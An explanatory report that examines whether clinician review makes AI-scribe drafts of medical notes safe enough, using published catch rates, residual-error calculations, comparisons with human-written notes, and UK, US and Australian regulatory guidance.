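- **A second reader.** Professional transcriptionists caught most of the serious errors in dictated notes, but a busy colleague might not do as well. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors would together catch 75% if their misses were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because both may miss the same plausible errors or rely on each other. A second full review would also roughly double the time spent checking.

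### Planting errors in routine work

A hospital could occasionally put a known error into a draft, see whether the clinician corrects it, and then reveal the error. This would measure how often clinicians catch errors in ordinary work. Knowing about the program might also make clinicians more alert, because they would expect errors more often.

If 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a natural error, the reviewer in the signal detection model described earlier catches 7% of those errors, or one or two. Planting errors in another 80 of the drafts would raise the error rate to 10% and the catch rate to 32%. The reviewer would then catch about six of the 20 natural errors, but would also wrongly flag about 14 correct drafts instead of one and spend time on the planted errors. Few hospitals would accept so many planted errors for such a small gain, though the gain could be larger if natural errors were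 more common.

Measuring the catch rate would take far fewer planted errors. About 96 are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. If 1% of notes had a planted error, a doctor who signs 100 notes a week would take almost two years to review 96 of them, but a department of 20 such doctors would take five weeks. The results would therefore be more useful for judging a department or a drafting tool than for judging an individual doctor.

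None of the studies described here planted errors in live drafts. Software that did this would have to restore the correct text before a note entered the record or a message reached a patient, since a failure could harm someone. A hospital could start with visit notes, which it can hold for a few minutes after signature, and avoid urgent messages, where even a short delay could matter.

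## Judging whether clinician review is a sufficient safeguard

To judge whether review makes AI drafts safe enough, a health system has to know how many errors will remain in its signed documents and how many there would be if clinicians wrote them without AI. It can roughly estimate the remaining errors from published figures. The number without AI is harder to find, because most comparisons with human writing use unreviewed AI drafts.

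### Calculating what is left after review

For *N* drafts with an average of *e* errors each, a catch rate of *c* and *f* new errors added by reviewers,

residual errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) + *f*

In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of rated drafts. If each affected draft has one such error, 1,000 drafts would contain 53. The table shows how many would remain after review at three measured catch rates, assuming reviewers add no new errors.

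| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Serious errors left in 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Planted errors in portal replies | 35 |
| 49% | Clinically significant errors in dictated notes | 27 |
| 82% | Unsupported additions in pediatric emergency discharge documents | 10 |

None of these catch rates comes from AI scribe notes, and each covers different types of error, so the true number for a hospital's scribe could be well outside the range of 10 to 35.

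The 5.3% is also too low if physicians overlooked some serious errors when they rated their drafts. Suppose they corrected only the errors they noticed. If they noticed a third of them, the 53 errors would imply 159 in total, and 106 would remain instead of 35. If they noticed 82%, there would be about 65 in total, and 12 would remain.

Other counts of serious errors are far higher. The Hospitalist cites a 2025 study, led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University, that tested five scribes and found an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would contain 3,000 such errors, and clinicians who caught 82% of them would still miss 540. Anderson's threshold for harm was probably lower than the one at UC Davis, so a hospital should use the same definition of a serious error for both the error rate and the catch rate.

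The errors that reviewers introduce could also matter. If clinicians catch one third of the 53 errors, they remove about 18, so review would have no net benefit if they also added 18 equally serious ones. That seems unlikely, but none of the studies described here counted the serious errors that clinicians add to a scribe's notes.

### Comparing AI drafts with human notes

Fox and colleagues call a 2026 Veterans Health Administration study the largest comparison of several AI scribes on the same visits. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the study's researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, without knowing which were AI-written.

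The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The Hospitalist reports an especially large gap for a visit about back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3.

The recordings were fairly demanding. According to NEJM Clinician, two had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and in one both people wore masks. The gap was wider with noise or masks. The clinicians weren't writing between real appointments, so their notes may have been better than the ones they sign on a busy day. Professional human scribes, whom the study didn't include, might have done better still.

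Anderson pointed out that the study didn't test the edited note that would enter the chart. The study is good evidence that scribes' drafts need work, but not that an edited draft is worse than a note the clinician wrote alone. A quality score also doesn't show how many errors a note contains, since a note can lose points for being long or badly organized. The scale can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 220 emergency department notes were each rated twice on an earlier version of the scale, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.07, where 1 is perfect.

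Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared errors more directly. They used 97 recordings of real outpatient visits from Suki AI, the scribe company where several of them worked. Suki's software wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist wrote another from the same audio and transcript. Two reviewers, who didn't know which note was which, found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes.

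The AI notes were unreviewed drafts. To lower the share containing hallucinations from 31% to the physicians' 20%, clinicians would have to remove every hallucination from about 35% of the affected notes (11/31) without adding any. Clinicians caught errors at close to that rate in the planted-error test of portal replies, so reviewed AI notes might contain hallucinations about as often as physicians' notes.

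But the human notes in this study were also unusual. The specialists had never met the patients, and a single physician wrote all the human notes for each specialty. A treating doctor would remember the visit, which should prevent some errors, but might write the note hours later in a hurry, which could cause others. Fox and colleagues also argue that if a fifth of physicians' notes are judged to contain hallucinations, that result reflects the standard used as much as the notes.

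Counting only hallucinations may favor the physicians' notes. The reviewers rated the AI notes as more thorough (4.22 out of 5 against 3.80) but slightly less accurate (3.98 against 4.13), and they preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%. If a missing symptom counts as an error just as an invented one does, the AI drafts might be better than the physicians' notes even before review.

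In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6 across 18 pairs. The AI notes were again more thorough and slightly less accurate. The clinicians' notes seem to have come from their usual practice, which may help explain why they did worse than the clinicians' notes in the Veterans study.

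A fair test would compare reviewed AI notes with clinicians' own notes on the same kind of visit and count errors in both by the same standard. The NYU Langone study of hospital summaries, in which residents edited both AI and human drafts, came close, but its models are now old.

### Relying on a clinician who knows the patient

Many doctors and institutions regard review by a responsible clinician as an adequate check. The clinician saw the patient and can often tell at once that a plausible statement is false. Bala (2026) argues in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that it takes a physician to check whether the words are true, and not just correct. One draft at UC Davis, for example, recorded diabetes in a woman who didn't have it, an error that a doctor who knew her could reject without opening her chart.

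Responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to be careful. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* recommends that a qualified clinician review all clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* calls effective human involvement the best way to ensure patient safety, although it concerns diagnosis rather than drafted notes. This view has some support in practice, since emergency doctors in Melbourne restored nearly three missing details per note.

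However, clinicians can miss an error even when they know the correct information. In the planted-error test, most physicians missed a misspelled drug name, which they presumably knew how to spell. Errors also reach patients' records when the doctor was in the room. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scribe that wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In another case, the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had nerve damage.

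Patients sometimes find these errors before clinicians do. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient who found a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary, which staff called a typo. The patient recognized the mistake because they worked in healthcare, but many other patients wouldn't know enough to question a diagnosis.

These cases show that review can fail, but not how often. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 stories through a survey that people chose to answer. Patients also never see the errors that clinicians correct, so their stories can't show how many errors review catches.

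### The limits of vigilance

Critics argue that hospitals shouldn't depend on clinicians staying alert. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter warn against relying too heavily on human oversight to make AI safe, and suggest ways to design systems to help clinicians stay vigilant. Johns Hopkins professor Christopher Myers says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI tools risk placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". AHRQ concludes that keeping humans "in the loop" is not enough.

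Clinicians may become less vigilant when errors are rare. At the UC Davis rate, a clinician reads about 18 drafts without a serious error for each draft that has one.

Clinicians may not have much time to check, either. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite a study in which AI scribes saved only 34 seconds per note. They warn that health systems may expect clinicians to see more patients because of the promised time savings. If a clinic fills the saved time with appointments, it can't count on clinicians to use that time for review.

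This is a strong argument against using review to make up for poor drafts, but a weaker one against using drafts at all, because unreliable review can still be sufficient if the drafts are good enough. If only ten of every 1,000 drafts had a serious error and clinicians caught a third of those errors, about seven would remain, fewer than the ten that remain when clinicians catch 82% of 53.

Some of the argument also applies better to diagnostic AI than to drafted notes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as probably cancerous when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to justify skipping a biopsy and may be liable if the tool was right. A doctor who changes "10 mg" to "5 mg" in a note usually doesn't have to justify the change. With notes, the main difficulty is noticing the error,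 and closer attention, better tools or more time could help.

### Using the human record as the standard

Clinicians' own records contain many errors, so it may be unfair to demand that reviewed AI notes have none. *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, in Pharmacy Business, reports that the mistakes patients find range from wrong personal details to missing diagnoses and treatments. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing visits in which about half of the patient problems discussed were missing from the health record. On the view that reviewed AI notes should be compared with notes written without AI, even 35 serious errors per 1,000 would be acceptable if the notes written without AI had 50.

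The principle is reasonable, but these figures don't establish the 50. A patient may find one mistake in decades of records, so the share of patients who have found a mistake isn't an error rate per note. Some of the problems missing from the nursing records were outside the nurse's role or not serious enough to record, so omitting them wasn't necessarily an error. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' notes.

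It also matters which human-written notes AI drafts are compared with. Topaz and colleagues report that in randomized trials, human scribes were more than four times as likely as clinicians working alone to produce notes that physicians rated accurate. A hospital that could afford human scribes might reasonably compare AI drafts with scribes' notes, while a clinic that couldn't would use the notes its doctors type themselves.

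Even if AI notes are as accurate on average as clinicians' own, some patients could be worse off. Topaz and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition makes significantly more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. Suppose clinicians' own notes have 30 serious errors per 1,000 for every group of patients, while reviewed AI notes have 20 per 1,000 for nine tenths of patients and 100 per 1,000 for the rest. The AI average is 28, slightly better than the clinicians' 30, but one patient in ten has a much less accurate record. A hospital would have to count errors separately for each group to detect this.

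Even if AI-drafted notes are better than the ones clinicians used to write themselves, a hospital may not have done enough. If a cheap change to the software would halve the remaining errors, the hospital has good reason to make it.

### Who is responsible

Regulators generally make clinicians responsible for what they sign. Bala quotes 2025 safety guidance on AI scribes from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, which describes automation bias as a risk for any clinician who assumes that a scribe's note is correct and leaves nothing out. It also states that responsibility for the quality and accuracy of AI-generated information in the record "remains with the clinician". Tired clinicians may still miss errors even when they are responsible for them.

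California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, requires a disclaimer on certain AI-generated messages to patients about their health, but exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. The exemption applies even if the clinician misses errors. If the replies in the planted-error test had been real messages covered by this law, those that physicians reviewed and sent with errors would not have needed a disclaimer.

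On July 29, 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance on which scribes count as medical devices and so have to meet device regulations. Software that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation, or drafts a letter or discharge summary for a clinician to review, is not a device, but software that suggests diagnoses is. A summarizing tool can also become a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis or improves patient outcomes.

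One of MHRA's examples of a medical device is a scribe that saves its transcripts without review and then orders tests on its own. Because the example combines both features, it doesn't show how MHRA would treat a scribe that saved unreviewed transcripts but ordered nothing. The legal test is the product's intended purpose, so a lack of review alone might not make it a medical device.

MHRA also tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design before they rely on warnings, which it ranks as the weakest protection. A reminder to check the draft is only a warning. But the guidance doesn't cover the safe use of scribes that aren't medical devices, and MHRA refers hospitals to NHS England for advice on that.

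According to BMJ's *AI scribes*, some doctors and patient advocates object that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. They also worry that scribes compress recordings by discarding sound the software treats as unimportant. If that removes part of what a patient said, a doctor may not be able to recover it by replaying the stored audio.

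The rules may still change. Healthwatch England, which published its findings in July, called for consistent national standards, including on how clinicians should check summaries. At the end of August, 27 different scribes were in use in England. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) made 44 recommendations on September 10. The government has since accepted all of them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

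Topaz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not specifically oversee most AI scribes, because these are often classed as administrative tools. They also described liability for scribes' errors as unresolved. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also says there is little case law. If no other party can be held liable, the hospital trust or primary care provider, which can't delegate its duty of care to the patient, may be responsible. Hospitals therefore have their own legal reasons to find out whether review works.

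### Whether anyone has to measure it

NHS England comes close to requiring the necessary evidence, but neither its guidance nor its 2026 letter to health service leaders tells hospitals to measure the share of errors that clinicians catch. The guidance tells hospitals to ask suppliers about rates of errors and omissions, audit clinical documentation regularly, and analyze their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, adds that boards should consider automation bias and make sure that users review and approve the output.

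An audit of signed notes would at least measure the errors that remain after review, which matter most to patients. In a sample of 300 notes, a hospital would expect about 11 serious errors if the true rate were 35 per 1,000, and about three if it were 10 per 1,000. A sample of that size would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart, provided the auditors had recordings or transcripts to check the notes against.

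If the hospital had also kept the original drafts, the auditors could compare them with the signed notes and see whether a high number of remaining errors came from poor drafts or poor review. Applying the same standard to notes that clinicians wrote without AI would provide the missing human comparison. The main expense would be the auditors' time, and the hospital would have to ensure that the scribe's drafts and recordings were kept long enough for the audit, with suitable privacy protections.
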